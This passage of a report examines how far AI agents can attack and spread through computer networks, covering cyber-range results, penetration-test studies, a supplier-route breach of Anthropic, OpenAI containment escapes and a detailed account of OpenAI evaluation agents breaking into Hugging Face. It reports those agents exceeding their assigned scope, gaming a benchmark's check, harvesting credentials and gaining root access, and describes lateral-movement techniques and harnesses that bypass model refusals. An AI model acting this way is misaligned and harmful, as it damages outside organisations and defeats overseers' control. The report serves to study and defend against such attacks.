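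GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is about 74 to 100 per cent. The interval for 11 out of 11 is nearly the same, so the finished runs aren't enough to tell which model is better.

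The two models do differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours in Constantin's headline can't be typical, since at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took 15.4 hours or more. $168 is a small sum for anybody who wants a company's research data, and a model that costs less than half as much per success lets an attacker try more than twice as many networks on the same budget.

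A setup mistake made the range easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach protected internal services, including the servers that manage accounts, without first taking over the outward-facing machines. The results are therefore weaker evidence about whether models can take over those machines than about what they do once they can reach internal services. A run also counted as solved when the model recovered one administrator's password in scrambled form, so the results don't show how many machines the model could have gone on to use, or whether it would have found anything valuable on them.

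On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero and GPT-6 Astra got full marks, but the gap was much smaller in another company's tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates in simulated network attacks of 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's tasks in this category were apparently too easy to show much difference between the models, so the similar scores are poor evidence that the two are equally dangerous.

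Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The same model solved Zero Energy, which AISI calls a hardened network. The two organisations most likely mean different things by "hardened", so a reader has to check which protections a range had. Zero Energy lacked some that many companies use, including a security team watching for the attack.

Public versions of these OpenAI models have safeguards that AISI had disabled, so a criminal with an ordinary account might not get the same results. Downloadable models offer less protection, because users can run them without the developer's filters. In July, AISI reported that recent downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap also held for cyber ranges, downloadable models would have matched the first Mythos Preview between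 August and November 2026. This projection is rough because Mythos Preview was well above the earlier trend, and AISI found that Kimi K3, a leading downloadable model, still trailed the best closed US models.

### The Windows network study

AISI's published figures show how far models got, but much less about why they failed. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at lateral movement on an isolated network of Windows machines. The researchers were from Canada's National Research Council and the University of Windsor, and did the work on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Each attack began from a foothold, as in an assumed-breach test, and the goal was to read a protected file elsewhere on the network and then clean up.

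In this system, a planner chose the next task and wrote the commands, a separate program ran them on the network, and a judge decided from the output whether the task had succeeded. Within each run, the same language model served as both planner and judge. Mamun and colleagues made up two scenarios. One had nine tasks, and the other was harder, with ten tasks that required the attacker to move through more machines and take over an administrator's account for the whole domain.

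The experiment had three modes, which differed in how much help the model received. In the first, a human expert supplied the full list of tasks and a way to check each one. In the second, the model wrote its own plan. In the third, it received only the goal and basic facts about its foothold, and had to map the network before it could plan. The table gives the tasks completed in the easier scenario.

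| Model | Expert's plan | Model's own plan | Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 of 9 | 2 of 10 | No result |

Each figure comes from the best of several runs, so it doesn't show how often a model succeeds. A model that finished once and failed nine times would get the same figure as one that finished every time. The denominators also differ, because a model that writes its own plan sets the number of tasks. Splitting an easy task into four would raise a model's score without getting it any closer to the file.

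The number of tasks a model completed doesn't show whether it reached the file. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given only the goal, completed 16 of its 20 tasks but didn't reach the file. Claude Opus 4.5, working from its own plan, completed 19 and missed the one that was supposed to produce an administrator's credentials. It then found another way to the file and read it, so a defender who had blocked that one task might have wrongly believed the attack was over.

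The expert's plan sometimes helped a great deal. With it, Sonnet 4.5 completed all nine tasks in 17 minutes using about 129,000 tokens, whereas its run with only the goal took more than three hours and about 1.25 million tokens. But Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 completed a smaller share of the expert's tasks than of the tasks in their own plans. In the harder scenario, all four models tested did best with the expert's plan, though none completed more than six of the ten tasks.

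For the accounting firm, the runs with an expert's plan probably represent the most dangerous kind of intruder, someone who already knows the network. A former employee might be able to plan the attack themselves, but a stranger who sends a malicious invoice would usually have to leave the planning to a model.

Most failures occurred while the models were carrying out the plan. They had trouble running commands on the right machine, and more trouble with credentials. In one run, Sonnet 4.5 spent 29 minutes searching for an administrator's credentials and failed to find them. It then carried on as though it had them, reused an old password that didn't work on the new machine, and never reached the goal. Mamun and colleagues compare the models to junior operators who depend on explicit instructions, rather than to professional red-teamers.

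That comparison is already dated for the best models, given what GPT-6.2 Astra did without a plan. The longest run in the study also used only about an eightieth of the tokens that AISI allows, and AISI found that models keep making progress as the budget grows. DeepSeek V3.2's low scores are weak evidence of what it could do, because the outside service hosting it repeatedly returned errors of the kind caused by too many requests.

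The judge is another source of error. For the runs with an expert's plan, the researchers checked all of its decisions against the logs and found that they matched the success criteria. They describe no such check for the other two modes, and they report that superficial output could mislead the judge. The scores for those two modes, which are closest to an autonomous attack, are therefore the least certain.

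### The software around the model

*Incalmo* (2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, tried to prevent the kind of failure that Mamun and colleagues describe. Its system, also called Incalmo, lets a language model plan in broad terms and leaves the details to other software. At the accounting firm, the model might plan a move from the bookkeeper's laptop to the backup server. Specialised programs would then work out the commands, run them and return the results, so the model would never have to write exact code.

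Incalmo, a system that uses a language model to attack networks, was able to obtain critical assets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, though not necessarily on every run. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model use. The system worked with a variety of language models, and even a small one, Claude Haiku 3.5, succeeded in most of the networks. The researchers concluded that Incalmo's layers of software mattered more than the size of the model.

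Mamun and colleagues object to this way of testing because a layer that handles the commands hides the syntax errors and failed recoveries that stop models in practice, which makes the model look more capable than it is. They are right if the aim is to learn about the model alone. But attackers can build or buy such a layer, so a defender who wants to know what attacks to expect on the network should test models with the best software available and treat results from a plain set of tools as a minimum.

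The consulting firm Booz Allen found a similar effect in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the firm tested nine American and nine Chinese models on a corporate network, and only Claude Mythos completed the exercise unaided. The firm then gave the 15th-ranked model an attack harness, software that guides a model through an intrusion, and that model matched Claude Mythos. This was one model with one harness, but it shows that a low rank in such a test doesn't make a model safe to ignore.

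On Zero Energy, by contrast, the choice of model decided the outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run and the two newer models failed none. A possible explanation for the difference from Incalmo is that supporting software can carry out actions its programmers already know about. That may be enough on a network with familiar weaknesses, but it helps less when the attacker has to discover something new, as the models did on Zero Energy. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and AISI notes that better software around a model could improve its results.

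Both kinds of evidence make it hard to apply range scores to the invoice agent, which has neither Kali's tools nor a harness. The scores would apply fairly directly if planted text got the agent to run a malicious program, because the attacker could then operate their own well-equipped model through the bookkeeper's machine. They apply much less well to an attacker limited to the agent's own tools and accounts, which none of these studies measured.

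## Tests on working networks

AISI left the planted route out of Zero Energy, but it built the network for a test. A network that people use for work has old servers, forgotten accounts and odd settings that no designer would think to include. An agent that makes a mistake on a working network can destroy somebody's data, so testers limit what it may do, and those limits affect what they can measure. In the tests described here, as in those on simulated networks, people told the agents to look for weaknesses.

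### ARTEMIS on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten professional testers run penetration tests on the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines, most running Unix-type systems. The university already scanned for known weaknesses every month and set deadlines for fixing them. The testers and agents worked from the same kind of virtual machine and had an account with a student's permissions.

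ARTEMIS is the research team's own agent system. A supervising model keeps a task list and sends sub-agents to probe different machines. Up to eight sub-agents worked at once in this test. Another component tries to reproduce each weakness before ARTEMIS reports it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Each version ran for 16 hours, and the team scored the first ten hours to match the time the professionals had.

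Each valid weakness earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to find and exploit.

| Participant | Reports | Valid reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
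| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |
| Claude Code, MAPTA and Incalmo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. It outscored the winner on severity, 54 points to 44, but scored lower on difficulty. The ranking is uncertain because the team scored only one run of each version and says the samples were too small for statistical tests. The models date from 2025 and are much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, so a firm should expect a more capable attacker today.

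Incalmo succeeded in nearly all its simulated networks but scored zero in this test on a working network. It got stuck while surveying the network because it follows a rigid plan of tasks. Success in simulated networks may therefore not carry over to working ones. Claude Code and MAPTA also scored zero, but because they refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and never refused, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the surrounding software and the wording of the instructions. Defenders can't assume that a model that refuses a task in one product will refuse it in another.

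The agents raised many more false alarms than the people did. Reviewers rejected seven of ARTEMIS's 22 reports, including one duplicate, and two of the professionals' 71. In one case ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the site had only sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen this immediately. Mistakes like this would inflate a count of the accounts an agent reached if the count relied on the agent's own reports.

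ARTEMIS's reputation for being cheap comes from its weaker version. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional, but it finished seventh. The mixed version, which finished second, cost $59 an hour. Over ten hours, each valid report cost about $30 with the GPT-5 version and $66 with the mixed version. A professional at $60 an hour who made the group's average of 6.9 valid reports would cost about $87 per report. The agents' figures don't include the cost of supervision. A member of the research team followed every agent session live and could end it, while one of the university's IT staff monitored the network.

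### Beyond the first weakness

The study's score adds up separate weaknesses, as a penetration test usually does. It doesn't count how many machines or accounts anyone reached, so it doesn't show how far an intruder could spread. One professional earned 13 points for finding login details that worked on several systems, which is what an intruder needs to move through a network, and 14 for getting into a server's management controller with its factory password.

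The participants' behavior provides some evidence. The professionals used credentials they had found to move to other machines and gain higher permissions. The best of them were more likely to build on a weakness they had found, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report it and go on to the next target. In one case, ARTEMIS reported minor faults in a remote-control device but missed that the device gave control of a Windows machine, which eight of the ten professionals noticed.

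Both of the mixed version's rejected reports were claims of further access of this kind. One was about getting into a database through a shared folder, and the other was about using the same credentials on several systems. They were among the reports most directly relevant to spread.

Agents may still be able to spread through a real network despite these results. The team asked for every weakness the agent could find and gave credit for each one, so an agent had little reason to follow a single route to the end. An agent told to reach the payroll data might have acted differently. But the instructions can't explain everything, since the professionals were also scored on their findings and still went further.

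Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and it found each at least once. They conclude that it had more trouble spotting weaknesses than exploiting them. A model that spotted more weaknesses could therefore have gone further with the same technical skill.

ARTEMIS also got into an old server that none of the professionals could access. They gave up when their browsers refused to load its outdated login page, but ARTEMIS used a command-line tool that could ignore the problem. A firm that has only used human testers may have routes into its network that they never tried and an agent could use.

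### AISI's search of its own platform

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search in which AISI attacked a staging version of the platform its researchers work on. A staging version is a separate installation for trying out changes before they go live. This one had the same defences as the live platform but no real data, so attacking it removed most of the danger to users.

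This was an assumed-breach test in which the imagined attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access to a developer's virtual machine. The attacker's goals were to gain higher permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. Coding agents often have similar access, so the starting point is a good match for a hijacked agent, although the testers supplied the goals.

Staff had a coding agent review the platform's source code, ran models as autonomous attackers in the staging version, and had a security researcher direct a model and approve each action. The autonomous attackers and the supervised model both found a fault in the way the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could chain five steps to move laterally into other users' workloads and data without those users clicking on anything.

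One model found this route for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow it but thought a routine review was unlikely to find it. A permission graph would probably have missed it too. AISI has since fixed it, along with other faults in access control, infrastructure settings and the software supply chain. The findings applied equally to the live platform.

The source-code review produced the most reports rated high or critical, but also the most noise. An experienced engineer found that many of the problems were less serious than the model had rated them, or that nobody could exploit them in practice. Some were deliberate compromises by AISI, and others had a safeguard elsewhere in the code that the model hadn't checked. This method was the easiest to start but took the most staff time. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, but that is a poor measure of its total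 cost because engineering, security and cyber staff all worked on it.

During the test, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, so a firm with only that kind of system might not have learned of the attack. A more advanced system detected some of the aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

AISI says every model it used found something worth fixing, but doesn't name the models or report how many attempts failed. The £150 is therefore the cost of one successful attempt, and the expected cost of a success, including failed attempts, could be several times higher. The case shows that a current model can spread through a defended cloud platform from an ordinary user's account.

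### Cathedral and Anthropic

AISI's staff knew the system they were attacking. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its agents had entered the internal systems of Anthropic, a company it didn't work for. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours.

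*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral worked under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders test the company's systems and report what they find. The software belonged to suppliers of ordinary business tools. Cathedral's draft report says its agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

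Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of its sales, HR and IT systems. It said its source code, its model weights (the trained parameters) and customers' conversations with Claude were untouched. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of failing to disclose all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

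Both companies agree that Cathedral reached internal business data, and Cathedral's reported findings don't include model weights. The companies disagree mainly about how much this matters. But if Cathedral did stop as early as it could, its failure to reach the weights is poor evidence that they were safe, because a tester who chose not to try the internal barriers would have got the same result as one stopped by them.

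The 12-hour figure may also understate how long the attack took. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports Anthropic's statement that Cathedral first spent several days trying, without success, to break into Anthropic's own software (*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026). If the 12 hours cover only the later attempt through suppliers' tools, the full effort took days. The figure doesn't show how much of the work people did.

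Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The government-services organisation did much worse, learning of its breach only from CISA. But Anthropic's "same day" could mean ten minutes or most of a working day, and the agents had already reached confidential data.

Both companies have an interest in how the public sees this, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic has customers to reassure. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the draft at the Washington Post's invitation. Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, 凤凰网 reports. Stamos also called the connection of outside applications to company systems a huge problem for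 everyone, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026). Anthropic says it has no evidence that anyone else used the same weaknesses.

The case is good evidence that a company's reach calculation has to include its suppliers. For example, the accounting firm's online payroll service might hold a key to the firm's shared drive so it can file payslips there. An intruder in the payroll service could then reach the drive without going through the bookkeeper's laptop or the invoice agent. The firm's directory of accounts might show the key, but not who could get hold of it at the payroll service.

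### OpenAI's tests of its own containment

AI developers also need to consider the network on which they train and test models. A model in development may not have finished its safety training, so the developer needs to know whether it could get out of its test environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, states that the company's strongest models continually test this containment.

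Some results are public. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that the company had meant to isolate. These reports are credible evidence that OpenAI's barriers had gaps, because a company has little to gain from inventing such failures. OpenAI says it has since strengthened the barriers. However, a list of successes doesn't show how hard the agents had to search, and a search that finds nothing gives assurance only against models of about the same ability. A misaligned model might also not disclose an escape route it found, leading the developer to wrongly conclude that none existed.

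These tests measure whether an agent can leave a closed environment, a step that comes before most of what this report calls lateral movement. An office agent such as the bookkeeper's faces no comparable barrier because the firm has already connected it to the mailbox and the shared drive.

According to a Japanese account of the November statement, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's training runs without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, a central mechanism can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is much shorter than the hours that models needed on Zero Energy, but the 35 seconds start only when a person or system gives the order, so any delay in noticing an escape gives the agent more time. Stopping the model's output also wouldn't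 necessarily stop a program that the agent had already started on another machine.

### How rules of engagement change the result

Rules of engagement are the agreed limits on what testers may attack, which methods they may use and when they must stop. On a live system, these limits protect people who never agreed to take part. Lin and colleagues note that even a large network scan, normally one of the first steps of a test, can slow services that people depend on. Their rules prohibited destroying data, locking users out of their accounts and sending deceptive messages. They also placed suppliers, cloud providers and the rest of the university off limits.

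These rules are sensible, but each removes a route that a criminal could take. Cathedral's agents entered Anthropic through suppliers' software, which the university's rules would have forbidden. Deceptive email is another such route, and an agent with a mailbox could easily send it. A test that forbids both may underestimate how far a hijacked agent could spread through a network that is vulnerable to either.

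Other precautions can make the attacker look stronger. The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. A real attacker might have got no further than the first such action. Readers therefore can't treat the results as a simple underestimate and adjust them upward, and the study can't provide a realistic time to detection.

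Suppose the accounting firm lets its testers run the invoice agent against the live network, but they must end a run as soon as the agent obtains an administrator's password. Four runs reach 3, 5, 5 and 8 machines, and the rule ended both runs that reached 5. The agent might have used the password to reach more machines, so those two results should be read as "at least 5". The true mean is therefore at least 5.25, and the true maximum is at least 8. A report that gives only the mean omits the most important result, that the agent obtained an administrator's password in half the runs.

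A copy of the network allows longer runs, as AISI's test shows, but it leaves out some of the weaknesses an agent could exploit on the working network. If the accounting firm copied its shared drive without the real files, the agent could not find the technician's note with the backup password. The firm could include the files, but then the test system would hold the confidential data that the copy was meant to protect.

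Supervision also limits the number of runs, because a person has to watch the agent and be ready to stop it. ARTEMIS sometimes had eight sub-agents working at once. If each run on a live network took 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, 12 runs would need about 185 hours of supervision. Collecting enough runs for a reliable success rate would therefore take a lot of staff time.

Lin and colleagues told their agents which addresses they could attack, and could stop an agent by ending its program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. They saw no agent leave the agreed scope, but a handful of closely watched runs is weak evidence that agents will stay within it elsewhere. Using a simulated network does not guarantee safety either. TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals Claude AI model hacked three companies during tests* reports that a networking error had left one simulated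 network connected to the live internet. Kok Tin Gan of the security company NyxLab, quoted by Fortune (2026), argues that safety increasingly depends on what authority an agent has and which of its actions need approval. On a live network, each approval also adds a delay that a real intruder would not face, so a closely supervised test is a poor measure of an agent's speed.

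## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In the tests described so far, people chose the target and could stop the attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in or noticed it at the time. The incident is the nearest thing to a measurement of how far misaligned agents can spread through a working network, but it is a rough one because nobody had decided beforehand what to record.

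The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. No outsider had hijacked them. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters for dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was allowed to attack one assigned program through one specified flaw, and Hugging Face was not among the targets.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

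### The timeline

The agents had no direct access to the internet. Many of them installed software through Artifactory, a shared package server that OpenAI ran on its internal network. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on this server and found a way to reach the internet through it. The table combines the dated events in OpenAI's incident report with the start and end of Hugging Face's reconstruction, as given in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

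| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the package server |
| 27 June | A first security alert; OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | A second alert, after the server fails; OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovered |
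| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from a Hugging Face production system |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on that system |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | The alert that leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | The two companies establish the link |

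On 27 June, a tool raised an alert after detecting scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had brought the server down, responders found an unauthorised administrator-level user. They rebuilt the server, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and withdrew the credential the agents had shared. According to OpenAI, incident response leaders did not yet know how significant the message board was. Agents regained internet access 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

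OpenAI took even longer to find out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. The alert two days later concerned odd activity in OpenAI's research systems. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in.

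### What the agents reached

OpenAI reports that agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that Hugging Face uses to process datasets, and gained root access, or full control, on at least one of the underlying machines. They also gained administrative access to other parts of the infrastructure, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, databases and staff messaging service.

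The 41 workers are a weak measure of spread, although they are the easiest part to count. They do the same job with the same software, so whatever worked on the first was likely to work on the next. One worker's account mattered far more, because agents used it to obtain a credential for the system that controls access to Hugging Face's clusters. With that credential, the agents could list about 54 destinations, although OpenAI describes them entering only a few. A report could put the reach at about 54 if it counted the destinations the agents could see, 41 if it counted the workers they controlled, or a few if it counted the clusters they entered.

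"Administrative access" also covers several levels of control. OpenAI describes the access in one cluster as equivalent to an administrator's but read-only, so the agents could inspect the cluster but not change it. In another cluster, the agents started a program with full access to the machine it ran on, which is considerably more serious.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and that its published software was clean. Agents did alter a private code repository and propose a change to the company's source code, but nobody merged the change.

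The agents reached systems beyond Hugging Face's. Before breaking in there, agents took over a sandbox run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal and used it as a base. They stored files in an account at another service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 19 July, agents took control of a cluster in OpenAI's own research network and read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool. Anyone reporting a single figure for reach therefore has to specify whose network it covers.

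These figures are minimums because the attack was cut short. At about 01:30 on 12 July, while it was still expanding, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks something outside the agents shut them down, but doesn't know what. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. How much further the agents would have gone is unknown, as it is for the accounting firm test runs that ended when the agent found an administrator's password.

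A permission graph like the one described earlier would have given almost no warning. OpenAI's policy allowed the agents to install packages and attack their assigned programs, so they had almost no permitted reach outside the company. They got out through previously unknown flaws in the package server, then used credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed on the public internet. Neither the flaws nor the credentials would have appeared on a graph drawn from OpenAI's own records.

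### How much effort it took

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the incident, counts 17,613 actions. The company says it rebuilt them from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, according to a passage quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The true number is higher, because the count includes only the actions the company could recover. The count also doesn't show how many actions worked, and OpenAI says the agents tried a variety of attacks that failed.

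METR counted agents instead of actions. About 1,200 used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Dividing the 17,613 actions by these 700 agents would not give a valid average (it comes to 25 each), because the two counts come from different records. A typical transcript in METR's collection was extremely long, often many millions of tokens, so most agents did far more than 25 things.

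The most quoted figure for speed is that agents went from running commands on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours, counted from 16:07 on 11 July. The time is about a day if counted from when agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face, and more than four days if counted from 7 July, when the first runs in METR's data launched.

Clock time also doesn't account for how many agents were working at once. METR identified 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. If 500 agents had worked for the full 13 hours, they would have put in 6,500 agent-hours. That overstates the effort, because many stopped early or spent time on other projects, but an attacker running a single agent shouldn't expect to finish in 13 hours. However, OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to one agent running the research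 model, so it is unclear how many of the 700 agents the attack needed.

### Applying the measures

The table applies the measures defined earlier in the report to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

| Measure | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, completion rate | Cannot be computed | One connected event, with no agreed goal |
| Steps completed | Cannot be computed | Nobody laid out a route in advance |
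| Machines and accounts reached | 41 workers; no full count of accounts | The total number of machines and accounts is missing |
| Privilege gained | Root on at least one machine; administrative access to clusters | Different levels in different clusters |
| Time taken | Under 13 hours | Depends on the starting event |
| Cost | Cannot be computed | OpenAI withheld the agents' budgets |
| Number of actions | At least 17,613 | Includes only recovered actions |
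| Time to detection | At most about 58 hours at Hugging Face; disputable at OpenAI | Depends on what counts as noticing |

The 700 agents shared credentials, tools and discoveries, so one agent's breakthrough quickly became available to the others. Because the agents were not independent, a success rate calculated from them as 700 separate trials would be misleading. Statistically, the incident is closer to a single run. It proves that such an intrusion can happen, but it can't show how often the same models would do this if OpenAI repeated the evaluation.

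Hugging Face must have noticed the agents less than 57 hours and 36 minutes after they first obtained data from its production system, at 04:38 on 11 July. The last recovered action came at the end of that period, after the company had cut them off. The attack fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that a slow weekend response caused some delay.

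OpenAI's time to detection could be one day or more than eleven, depending on which events are used to measure it. Agents took over the package server on the evening of 26 June, and an alert followed on the 27th. By this report's definition, that is a good result, and it came two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face. But the staff who noticed didn't recognise what they were looking at. The time from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July to the alert that led OpenAI to act was eleven and a half days. A single time to detection doesn't distinguish between missing an intruder and seeing one without understanding it, and the second was the bigger problem for OpenAI.

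Testers should also record the time until containment, as OpenAI's response on 19 July shows. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets, gained root access to a machine in OpenAI's cluster and created a new administrator account. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert from its monitors of model reasoning, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If staff had met that standard on 19 July, they would have stopped the runs about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

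OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning. But OpenAI built that monitoring with knowledge of the incident, and the alerts it received in June and July were not enough.

### Why so many agents took part

The incident provides some evidence of how often agents start an attack that nobody asked for, which scripted tests can't show. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If there were 20,000, the 1,200 that joined the main message board were 6 per cent of them. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already on the board took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

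Impossible tasks made an agent much more likely to end up on the board. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)). An agent that can't do its job in the permitted way has a reason to look for another way. The bookkeeper's agent could face the same situation if the firm gave it an invoice backlog without the access needed to clear it.

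OpenAI and METR differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI describes an attempt to cheat by finding the answers. Of 100 agents METR examined that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 were mainly interested in how the benchmark would score them, and about 30 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Many already knew how to produce the secret code that proves a task is complete. They believed that the scoring system would also read their transcripts and reject a code they had obtained improperly, so they searched for a way around this check. Much of the attack was therefore an effort to evade a check that OpenAI hadn't implemented, and an agent could have passed by just submitting the code.

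In the samples METR checked, agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, so ignorance of the rules was not the cause. One agent declined to take part, and another blocked a plan to email a researcher because it considered this social engineering, but such objections rarely changed what agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

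The message board makes it harder to distinguish a misaligned agent from a hijacked one. Agents read text that other agents had left in shared storage and carried out its requests, which is how a prompt injection spreads. Under this report's definitions, these agents still count as misaligned rather than hijacked, because no outsider wrote the text. But a defence that stops agents from acting on untrusted text, like the one Zha and Wang proposed, might have kept many of them out of the attack.

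METR's data also show how fast agents were recruited, which the worm experiments did not. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board, and after six hours 76 had. These figures can't be used to estimate how many others each agent recruits, because many agents found the board on their own while exploring the package server. Later growth came partly from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July.

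Customers' agents should be less likely to behave like this. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. OpenAI gives only the ratio, so the remaining risk is unclear. A company running thousands of agents would still face a serious risk if the rate fell from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but might not if it fell from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

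### Comparing the evidence

OpenAI based its account on its internal logs and its models' reasoning, and hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate the main findings. METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices with data that OpenAI supplied. Two other investigations used traces the agents had left in public. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* is by eight researchers, and *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* is by the security company HiddenLayer.

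| Investigator | Main evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal logs, transcripts and reasoning | Investigated its own failure |
| Hugging Face | 17,613 actions recovered from sandbox logs | Sees only the recovered part of the attack |
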